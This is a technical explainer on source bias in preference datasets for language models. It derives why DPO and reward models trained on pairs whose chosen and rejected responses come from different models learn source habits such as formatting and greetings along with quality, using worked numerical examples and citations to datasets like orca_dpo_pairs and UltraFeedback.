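# Source bias in preference data: when chosen and rejected responses come from different places

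## Preference pairs and the sources of their responses

Preference data are training data for language models in which each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training on these examples makes a model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones. Paying people to compare responses is expensive, so developers now often generate both responses with language models and use another model or a simple rule to label them. In many of these datasets, the chosen responses come from one source and the rejected responses from another. Source bias is the risk that a model trained on such pairs learns the traits of the chosen responses' source instead of whatever made those responses better.

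One prompt in Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, a dataset of 12,859 pairs, gives a sentence about the ground where the football club Ajax's amateur side plays and asks for its facts as a list of subject-predicate-object triplets. The prompt appears in *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-labelling software. The chosen response is a bare list of two triplets. The rejected response has essentially the same two, but it opens with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", explains afterwards what a subject and a predicate are, and ends by noting that other triplets may be possible. According to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the chosen responses in this dataset come from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. Nobody compared the two answers before labelling them, so the label rests on the assumption that the stronger model wrote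 the better one.

The label here is defensible, since the prompt asked for a list and only one response stops at the list. But a model could just as easily learn from this pair to drop the greeting, keep answers short, put text in quotation marks, or avoid the blank space that starts the rejected response. It could also learn to write like GPT-4 and unlike LLaMA-13B in general. Over thousands of pairs from the same two models, the lessons specific to one prompt should mostly average out, while the two models' habits recur. It is unclear how much of what remains is quality and how much is habit.

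### The two standard losses

A preference pair is a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$: a prompt $x$, the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. Most methods for training on such triples start from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores:

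$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95%.

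A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network, with parameters $\phi$, that estimates this score. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training looks for the parameters that make the labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

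where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A pair with equal scores costs $\log 2$, about 0.69. The cost falls towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead, and it keeps growing as the rejected one does. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second stage then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a frozen starting copy, the reference model.

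Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model being trained gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference model's probability. For any score $r$, the best possible outcome of the second stage is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its score:

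$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the score in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

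Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ drops out, because both responses answer the same prompt. What is left of the score is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

and the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with this score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

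The language model serves as its own reward model. A response's score is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with the most weight on pairs that the current scores rank in the wrong order.

Both losses use the Bradley-Terry model, so they depend on the two responses only through the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two score functions give the same preference probabilities if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Any trait that the two responses share cancels in the same way. Suppose the score contains a term $v \cdot g(y)$, where $g(y)$ is 1 if the response opens with a greeting and 0 otherwise. The greeting then adds $v\,(g(y^+) - g(y^-))$ to the difference. If both responses greet the user,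 or neither does, this is zero and the pair carries no information about $v$. In the Ajax pair it is $-v$, so training can reduce the loss by making $v$ smaller. If LLaMA-13B had written both responses, both would probably have had the greeting, and the pair would have carried no information about $v$.

Neither loss has a term for who wrote a response or who judged it. The orca_dpo_pairs file has just four columns, for the system prompt, the question, the chosen response and the rejected response. The sources can affect training only through the text of the responses.

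The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about the data, and the loss can be computed whether or not it holds. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that it may not hold for a given set of triples, and that it is then unclear whether the fitted scores recover the preferences in the data. The assumption is especially doubtful when a rule supplied the label, because the label then doesn't record an actual preference.

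### Where the responses come from and what decides the label

Making a preference dataset involves two decisions that are easy to confuse: where the responses come from, and how to determine which response in each pair is labeled chosen and which rejected. Here, a source is whatever produced a response. It is usually a particular model, but it can also be a particular prompt given to that model, a human writer, or an editing step. A judge (a person, a reward model or another language model) can compare the two responses to label them, or the label can follow from the source without anyone reading either response.

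Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, use these two decisions to sort the common datasets into three types: SS-RM (same source, with a reward model as judge), DS-RM (different sources, with a reward model as judge) and DS-Fix (different sources, with a fixed label). A human annotator can replace the reward model without changing the scheme. The fourth combination, same source with a fixed label, would be useless because fixing the label in advance for two samples from one model amounts to choosing at random.

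In the oldest part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, a single model with 52 billion parameters wrote both responses in each pair, and crowdworkers chose between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the workers chatted with the model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. This base portion has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The rest of the dataset can't safely be described as same-source. A second portion, of 54,000 comparisons, used models that generated several candidates (most often 16) and showed the one a preference model scored highest. A third, of 22,000, used a series of models that the researchers retrained roughly weekly, often with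 several in service at once. The two responses a worker saw could come from the same model or from different ones.

The labels are also noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A cheaper method, described in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), has since become popular. The model to be trained writes several responses to each prompt, often five, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

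For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and assembled a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They drew four different models at random for each prompt and gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow, such as one about honesty, to make the responses more varied. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The widely used "binarized" version reduces the four responses to a pair. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. The two responses in every pair therefore come from different models.

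Cui and colleagues were concerned that writing style might become a proxy for quality, so they included models of several sizes from the same series to make the same style appear in both good and bad responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores per model, which suggest that this worked only partly. The three Llama-2 chat models range from 3.39 for the smallest to 3.91 for the largest, so their shared style does appear at different score levels. Across the whole pool, though, the averages range from 2.57 for Falcon-40B-Instruct to 4.50 for GPT-4, which scored its own responses.

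Because of the pairing rule, those averages lead to different mixes of models among the chosen and rejected responses. Ignoring ties, if a model writes the best of the four responses with probability $w$, its response is chosen with probability $w$ and rejected with probability $(1-w)/3$. The two probabilities are equal at $w = 1/4$. A model that wins half of its groups is chosen three times as often as it is rejected, and a model that never wins appears only among the rejected responses.

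In orca_dpo_pairs, the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, and the label is fixed by source. Argilla's second tutorial, which has the same title as the first, describes the chosen side as "gpt4/3.5-turbo", so some of those responses may come from GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4. Argilla also tested the labels by having GPT-4-turbo score both responses in each pair. The rejected response scored higher in about 2,000 pairs, and about 4,000 were ties. The chosen response therefore did not score higher in nearly half of the dataset, even though a GPT model might be expected to favour GPT answers. Argilla's relabelled version is also in circulation, and Ivison and colleagues trained on it under the name "Orca Pairs", so results for "the Orca pairs" do not all concern source-labelled data.

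A fixed label is attractive because no judge has to score the responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) counts how many responses a judge has to score for each prompt under different rules. UltraFeedback's rule requires four scored responses. No scoring is needed under a rule that always prefers the 32-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen 3 to the 0.6-billion-parameter version, an approach the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have used.

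### Human writers, contrasting prompts and edits

A strong and a weak model are the most obvious pair of sources, but a pair can also combine human and model responses. In the dataset behind *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the accepted response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91%), and several models generated the responses the experts rejected. Most prompts have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones, so the same expert text appears in several pairs, each time with a different rejected response. A model trained on these pairs might learn what the experts know, but it might also learn how human prose differs from generated prose.

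*TOUMAII* (2026) presents a much larger example, with 4,515,503 pairs for teaching models to call software tools. The rejected responses come from a set of generator models. An automatic check compares each one with a reference answer, and pairs in which it finds no difference are discarded. This safeguard, which orca_dpo_pairs lacked, ensures that each rejected response differs from the reference in some way the check can measure, such as a wrong argument or calls in the wrong order. It does not remove other differences between the reference answers and the generators' output.

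A single model can also act as two sources if it is given different instructions. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) describes a method in which the model being trained answers each prompt twice, once with an instruction to write a top-notch response worth 10 out of 10 and once with an instruction to write a response worth some lower score. The first output becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one. Both come from the same weights, but because the instructions differ, any mannerism that the model associates with "top-notch" will appear in the chosen response whether or not it improves the answer.

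Source bias is subtler when one response is an edited copy of the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the image-understanding part of Llama 3, Meta's researchers had language models insert errors into good answers from an earlier training stage. The altered answer became the rejected response and the original the chosen one. In the human-labelled data, annotators could instead correct mistakes in the chosen response. Editing helps because most of the text in the two responses is identical and cancels in the loss. The remaining difference is the error plus any trace the editor leaves, which is always on the same side of the pair.

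### Measuring asymmetry

These constructions share a property that can be stated exactly. Let $p^+(s)$ be the share of chosen responses that come from source $s$, and $p^-(s)$ the share of rejected responses that do. The dataset is asymmetric if $p^+$ and $p^-$ differ for any source. A standard way to put a number on the gap is the total variation distance,

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \big|\,p^+(s) - p^-(s)\,\big|$$

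which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when no source appears on both sides.

The base portion of HH-RLHF has $A = 0$, and orca_dpo_pairs, whose chosen and rejected responses come from different models, has $A = 1$. Datasets labelled by a judge usually fall in between. Huang and Goyal took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B for each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the winner. Roughly 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma and 70% of the rejected ones from Mistral, which gives $A \approx 0.4$. In Argilla's relabelling of orca_dpo_pairs, with ties removed, about 6,900 pairs keep the GPT response as chosen and 2,000 do not, so $A$ falls from 1 to about 0.55. In both cases, judging each pair weakened the link between source and label but left much of it in place, and some link should remain if one model is better than the other.

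The value of $A$ depends on how finely one divides the sources. If "language model" counts as a single source, orca_dpo_pairs is symmetric. An overall figure can also miss asymmetry within kinds of prompt. Suppose a dataset compares two models on equal numbers of mathematics prompts and poem requests. If one model wins every mathematics prompt and the other wins every poem request, the chosen and rejected responses have the same overall mix of sources and $A = 0$, but on any given prompt the source determines the label.

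### Asymmetric and off-policy pairs

A response is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy otherwise. Being off-policy is different from asymmetry, where the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, although discussions of preference data often treat the two as the same complaint. Asymmetry depends only on the dataset, while whether the data is on-policy also depends on which model is being trained. When Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs in which Gemma-2-9B had written both responses, every response was off-policy but there was no asymmetry.

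| | Both responses share a source | The sources differ and the label follows them |
|---|---|---|
| Both on-policy | Samples from the model being trained, ranked by a reward model | Contrasting prompts given to the model being trained |
| One on-policy | Impossible | GPT-4o's response chosen, the model's own response rejected |
| Both off-policy | The base portion of HH-RLHF, used to train any other model | orca_dpo_pairs, used to train a third model |

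The contrasting prompts fit their cell a little loosely, because the model being trained wrote both responses with an extra instruction in front of the prompt, so neither is quite what it would have written to the prompt alone. The GPT-4o case is one of several that Wang and colleagues built. It combines both properties most directly, since distinguishing chosen from rejected responses amounts to distinguishing another model's text from the trained model's own.

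The two properties are also easy to confuse in experiments. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs sampled from the model being trained, on the same prompts. The researchers labeled both sets with the same preference model, PairRM, to hold the judge constant. But the UltraFeedback pairs are off-policy and each combines responses from two different models, while the new pairs are on-policy and each comes from one model, so either change could explain a difference in results.

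## What a model learns when the source decides the label

Suppose two models answer the same prompts without seeing each other's answers, and one model's answer is always the chosen response. The pairs in orca_dpo_pairs are roughly like this. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model trained on such pairs with any of the standard losses scores a response according to how many times more likely the chosen source is to write it than the rejected source. Quality affects the score only to the extent that it helps distinguish the two sources.

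### The density-ratio theorem

Let $p^+(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen response to prompt $x$ is $y$, and $p^-(y \mid x)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. Assume that the two responses are independent once the prompt is fixed. A theorem in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* implies that the Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest at the score

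$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any amount that depends only on the prompt. The fraction is the density ratio. Taking $c(x)=0$, a response that both sources write equally often scores 0, and one that the chosen source writes ten times as often scores 2.3.

The proof is short. Fix a prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and take two different responses $a$ and $b$. They can meet in the dataset in two ways. The pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected has probability $p^+(a)\,p^-(b)$, and the reverse has probability $p^+(b)\,p^-(a)$. So among all pairs made up of $a$ and $b$, the share in which $a$ is the chosen one is

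$$w = \frac{p^+(a)\,p^-(b)}{p^+(a)\,p^-(b) + p^+(b)\,p^-(a)}$$

Now turn this share into log-odds:

$$\log \frac{w}{1-w} = \log \frac{p^+(a)}{p^-(a)} - \log \frac{p^+(b)}{p^-(b)}$$

The right-hand side is a number for $a$ minus a number for $b$, which is the form the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Here the assumption follows from the arithmetic, even though the labels don't record anyone's preferences.

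Training finds these numbers because they minimize the loss. Let $d = r(a) - r(b)$. The average loss on the pairs made up of $a$ and $b$ is $-w\log\sigma(d) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-d)$. Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - w$, which increases with $d$, so the loss has a single minimum where $\sigma(d) = w$, and there $d$ equals the log-odds above. The log density ratio minimizes the loss on every pair at once, so no other score can do better. If both sources can write every response, the best score is fixed except for $c(x)$. If one source never writes some response that the other does, the ratio is zero or infinite, and the loss keeps falling as that response's score goes to minus or plus infinity. Language models give almost any text some probability, so for them the ratio is usually finite, but it can be very large.

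The theorem also has a converse. For any score $r$ and any rejected distribution $p^-$, if the chosen responses come from a distribution $p^+$ proportional to $p^- e^{r}$, the preference probabilities are the same as those of a judge who compares responses by $r$, even though no judge was involved. A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model is therefore no evidence that the labels reflect a judgement.

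The sources matter less when an annotator actually compares the responses. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the best score recovers the annotator's preferences. This holds for any distribution of pairs that covers all possible pairs. When the source decides the label, the labels contain no annotator preferences to recover.

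### Earlier derivations

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, had already derived the same score for what they called synthetic two-policy preference data. They wanted to train a model on a single sentence of feedback, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to the user's boss. In their method, C3PO, the model answers a prompt and then revises its answer to follow the feedback. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original answer the rejected one. Their derivation uses Bayes' rule to work out which policy wrote which response. On a toy problem with 100 possible actions, a score they fitted to 100 million pairs matched the formula.

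Their actual training pairs don't quite meet the assumption, because a revision depends on the answer it revises. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* uses pairs made by editing as its example of a strong violation, in which the Bradley-Terry model may no longer fit. If an editor turns $a$ into $b$ but never $b$ into $a$, the two appear in only one order, and the loss keeps pushing their scores apart no matter how common each is overall.

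Noise-contrastive estimation is an older, related method that fits a model of text by training it to tell real text from samples of a known noise distribution. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed a variant that ranks one real example above $K$ noise samples. With $K=1$, its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the real example as the chosen response and the noise sample as the rejected one. They proved that this variant finds the right distribution for any $K$, even when the normalising constant varies from one input to the next. That constant is the harmless $c(x)$ in preference data.

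In noise-contrastive estimation, the researcher knows the noise distribution and corrects for it, so the model learns the distribution of real text. Nobody makes this correction when training on preference pairs, so the model learns to give lower scores to responses with features typical of the rejected source.

### A worked example

Suppose source A writes all the chosen responses and source B all the rejected ones. A is correct 80% of the time and formats its answer as a list 90% of the time. B is correct 60% of the time and uses a list 10% of the time. Within each source, correctness and format are independent. There are then four kinds of response:

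| Response | Probability under A | Probability under B | Density ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 0.72 | 0.06 | 12 | 2.48 |
| Wrong list | 0.18 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| Correct plain answer | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 | −1.91 |
| Wrong plain answer | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.06 | −2.89 |

Being correct adds $\ln(8/3) = 0.98$ to the score and being a list adds $\ln 81 = 4.39$, each regardless of the other. A wrong list therefore scores 3.41 points higher than a correct plain answer, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a probability of about 0.97 of being preferred. This matches the data, since in 10,000 pairs about 972 would have a wrong list chosen over a correct plain answer and 32 would have the reverse.

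The score hasn't ignored correctness. Between two answers in the same format, it favours the correct one with probability 8/11, or about 0.73. But this preference is much weaker than the one for lists, and the reason is easy to see from the general formula. If a share $a$ of the chosen responses and a share $b$ of the rejected ones have some feature, and the feature is independent of everything else, its weight is

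$$\ln \frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)}$$

The formula has no term for how much the feature matters to a reader. It only measures how well the feature identifies the source.

Using a better model for the rejected responses can make format matter relatively more. If B improves until it is correct 75% of the time, the weight on correctness falls from 0.98 to 0.29, while the weight on lists stays at 4.39. A stock phrase that appears in only 2% of A's responses and 0.02% of B's would get a weight of 4.63, more than lists do. On a topic where A is less accurate than B, correctness gets a negative weight.

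Small differences between the sources also add up. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log density ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under A than under B, the response scores 9.8. Together, these differences outweigh both features in the example, even though no single word choice would reveal the source.

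The score depends on how source A differs from source B. If B also used lists 90% of the time, the weight on lists would be zero, even though the chosen responses were the same. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue from the density ratio that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, because rejected distributions that differ only on responses the chosen source rarely produces give similar ratios. That is plausible for quality, but the rejected source can matter just as much for style, since a habit affects the score only if the two sources differ in how often they show it.

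### What DPO does with the ratio

DPO uses the same loss, but as Rafailov and colleagues showed, its score is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Setting this equal to the log density ratio and solving for the model gives the best possible policy, meaning the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

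The two-stage recipe leads to the same policy, because its second stage multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Pan and colleagues proved the DPO result without assuming that anyone's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also rewrote it as the policy that minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^+) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^-) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

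where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The policy moves towards the chosen source and away from the rejected one, and a penalty keeps it near the reference model.

How far the policy moves depends on $\beta$. If the rejected source is the reference model, then at $\beta = 1$ the reference probabilities cancel and the policy becomes the chosen source exactly. At $\beta = 2$, as Stephan and colleagues point out, the policy is the geometric mean of the two sources. Below 1, it overshoots the chosen source. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value they used, the exponent on $p^+/p^-$ is 10, so the policy is proportional to $(p^+)^{10}/(p^-)^{9}$.

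To see what this does to a single habit, suppose the reference model shows the habit in half of its responses and the habit is independent of everything else. The theoretical optimum would then show it at these rates:

| Rate in chosen responses | Rate in rejected responses | Policy at $\beta = 1$ | Policy at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 98.8% | above 99.99% |
| 80% | 60% | 72.7% | 99.99% |
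| 55% | 45% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 51% | 49% | 52.0% | 69.0% |

The last two rows are the worrying ones. When one source opens with a greeting 55% of the time and the other 45%, few people would notice the difference by reading samples, yet at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy greets the user in nearly every response.

The second row has the same rates as correctness in the worked example. Its optimum is almost always correct, assuming the reference model is already right half the time. On a hard problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, multiplying the odds by $(8/3)^{10}$, or about 18,000, still gives a success rate below 2%. If lists were equally rare, multiplying their odds by $81^{10}$ would make them practically certain.

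Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, turned the formula around. They assumed that the chosen responses come from the reference model and asked which rejected distribution would lead DPO to a given target policy $\pi^*$. The answer is

$$p^-(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

In a synthetic test built to satisfy this condition, DPO converged to the target. The equation also shows that a small contrast between chosen and rejected responses can produce a large shift. If the reference model uses lists half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, a rejected source that uses them about 40% of the time is enough to move the optimum to 98% lists. This can happen even when the chosen responses are no better than the model's own.

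SPIN, a method from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), deliberately labels responses by source. The chosen responses come from a fine-tuning dataset and the rejected ones from the current model, and the process repeats with the updated model. The paper derives the same optimum, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, and interprets the score as a degree of belief that a response came from the dataset rather than the model. Its theory assumes that humans wrote the dataset responses, but its experiments used UltraChat200k, which contains dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. SPIN therefore trained the model to distinguish its own text from text generated by other models.

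If imitation is the goal, this is what the method should do, and the model has nothing left to learn once it matches the dataset. But repeated rounds may not produce that match. If every round reached its exact optimum, it would multiply the remaining log-difference between model and dataset by $1 - 1/\lambda$, which shrinks the difference only if $\lambda$ is above one half. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference would change sign and grow ninefold each round.

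### How far real training gets

Real runs don't reach these optima. In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe reward learning as imitation of the chosen responses and note that reaching their theoretical optimum would take full data coverage and infinite computation. Even a tiny problem takes a lot of data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* reports a synthetic experiment with only 16 possible responses and true scores between −1 and 1. The typical error was 0.24 after training on 128 pairs and still about 0.10 after 131,072.

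To reach a score gap of 4.39 at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in the worked example must also raise its log-odds of writing a list by 43.9. The gradient from each pair shrinks as the gap grows, and a typical run ends long before the log-odds rise that far. Results from Stephan and colleagues suggest how much also depends on the optimiser. With learning rates below $10^{-5}$, their model never followed the feedback well enough, even after several passes over the data. Raising $\beta$ above 0.1 made it follow the feedback less, as the formula predicts, but so did lowering it to 0.05, which the formula doesn't predict. Their loss had extra terms to protect the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts, so this isn't a clean test, but it is a reason not to treat the table above as a forecast.

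Stopping early reduces the bias but doesn't necessarily improve the balance between quality and style. If a score has one weight for each feature, all starting at zero, the first step moves each weight in proportion to half the difference between the feature's rates in the two sources. This is 0.4 for lists and 0.1 for correctness, a ratio of 4 to 1. At the optimum, the ratio between the two weights is about 4.5 to 1, so a short run gives lists nearly the same relative advantage as a long one. Early stopping does help against rare giveaways. The stock phrase reaches a final weight of 4.63, but its first step is proportional to 0.0099, about forty times smaller than the first step for lists.

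In a real network the balance is probably worse, because a list is easy to recognise and a correct answer often isn't. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) reports theory and experiments consistent with this. DPO learned the more distinguishable behaviours faster and, according to the paper, may neglect less distinguishable ones that matter more.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the log density ratio. When a model is too limited to do so, training produces an approximation that depends partly on how often each pair appears. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses in which DPO leaves the expected true reward lower than before training, even with unlimited pairs from a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model. Changing only how often each pair appears can reverse the outcome.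 With source-labelled pairs, the sources set both the labels and these frequencies, so one can't assume that a limited model's approximation will favour quality.

### When the two sides differ because of selection

Differences between chosen and rejected responses aren't always dangerous, and best-of-N data show why. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), who also proved the density-ratio theorem, consider a single model that writes $N$ responses to a prompt. An ideal judge picks the one with the highest true reward $r^*$ as the chosen response. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same model.

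Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the model has a reward no higher than that of $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower. Without ties, the difference $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is just the probability that the model writes $y$. The best of $N$ responses is $y$ if all of them score no higher than $y$ but not all score strictly lower, which has probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$. The learned score is therefore

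$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{F(y) - F^-(y)} + c(x)$$

Dividing out the fraction leaves the sum $F^{N-1} + F^{N-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{N-1}$. Both $F$ and $F^-$ increase with the true reward, so the sum does too. The learned score therefore ranks all responses exactly as the true reward does. When no single response is very likely, the learned score is close to $(N-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant, so it depends only on where the response ranks in the model's own output. The result also holds if the rejected response is the worst of a separate batch of $N$.

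The chosen responses can still look different from the rejected ones. Suppose a model is correct 70% of the time, and uses lists in 60% of its correct answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. A judge who looks only at correctness picks the better of two answers, breaking ties at random. The chosen answers are then correct 91% of the time and use lists 57% of the time, against 51% for fresh samples. But chosen and rejected responses use lists at the same rate among correct answers, and also among wrong ones, so the learned weight on lists is zero, while the weight on correctness is 1.47. If the model being trained couldn't recognise correctness, it would use lists as a proxy, but with a weight of only 0.25, compared with 4.39 in the two-source example.

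The rejected response usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one, picked either at random or because it is the worst. The guarantee is weaker here. Because the judge always picks the better response, any two responses appear in only one order, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, and there is no finite optimum unless something limits the size of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues showed that, for a bounded and convex class of score functions, the best score function approaches the one from the independent version as $N$ grows. The average squared difference in score gaps is at most a constant divided by $N-1$ when the rejected response is random, and the bound shrinks exponentially in $N$ when it is the worst. They give no numerical values for the constants, so the bounds are of little use for the common batches of four or five. Every pair still ranks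 the better response higher, so what lacks a guarantee is mostly the size of the gaps and how a limited model fits them.

A larger $N$ widens the gaps between scores, roughly in proportion to $N$, but it also concentrates the comparisons on the very best responses and leaves few in the middle of the range. In their synthetic experiment with independent rejected responses, $N=2$ did at least as well as larger values once there were 8,192 pairs, and was up to 10 points more accurate than $N=8$ at 131,072. They also tested real responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. In that test, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, but required twice as many generated responses. Small $N$ never became more accurate than large $N$ on the real data.

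Selection is safe for a reason that applies beyond best-of-N. Suppose one distribution $p(y \mid x)$ produces all the candidates, and the chance that a candidate ends up as chosen or as rejected depends only on its quality $q(y)$. If the two responses are independent, then $p^+$ is proportional to $p \cdot h^+(q)$ and $p^-$ to $p \cdot h^-(q)$ for some functions $h^+$ and $h^-$. The common factor $p$ cancels in the density ratio, which is proportional to $h^+(q)/h^-(q)$, so the model's habits don't affect it. As long as better responses are relatively more likely to be chosen, the score rises with quality, however different the two sides look. When the source decides the label, the ratio is $p_A/p_B$ and no common factor cancels. The result would also fail if the judge preferred lists, because $h^+$ would then depend on format as well as quality.

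A dataset can have more lists among its chosen responses without being biased, so the useful comparison is between responses of equal quality. Among correct answers, lists appear in 90% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones in the two-source example, but in 60% of both in the best-of-two example.

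## What a model learns when a judge labels responses from different sources

When a judge reads both responses before choosing, the weaker source can win. Pairs like that count against the idea that everything typical of the stronger source is good, so judging ought to keep a model from learning source habits. There is a serious argument that the protection is complete. It has three premises:

1. The label depends only on the prompt and the two texts. For responses $a$ and $b$, the judge prefers $a$ with some probability $J(a \succ b)$, whichever models wrote them.
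2. Whoever assembles the dataset selects pairs without regard to their labels. If $a$ and $b$ meet in a fraction $q$ of the pairs, then $a$ is the chosen one in a fraction $qJ$ and $b$ in a fraction $q(1-J)$. The share of wins for $a$ is $J$, because $q$ cancels.
3. The model can represent a score $r$ for which $J(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$ on every pair.

If all three hold, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model reproduces the judge's probabilities, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves in a corollary. The sources then affect only how often each pair appears.

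The earlier worked example shows how much this could help. Source A is correct 80% of the time and uses lists 90% of the time, compared with 60% and 10% for source B. Suppose each pair has one response from each source, and the judge scores a correct answer 2 points above a wrong one and ignores format. A then supplies 58% of the chosen responses, and lists make up 56% of the chosen responses but only 44% of the rejected ones. But when a correct list is compared with a correct plain answer, each wins half the time, so the best weight on lists is zero, down from 4.39 when the source decided the label.

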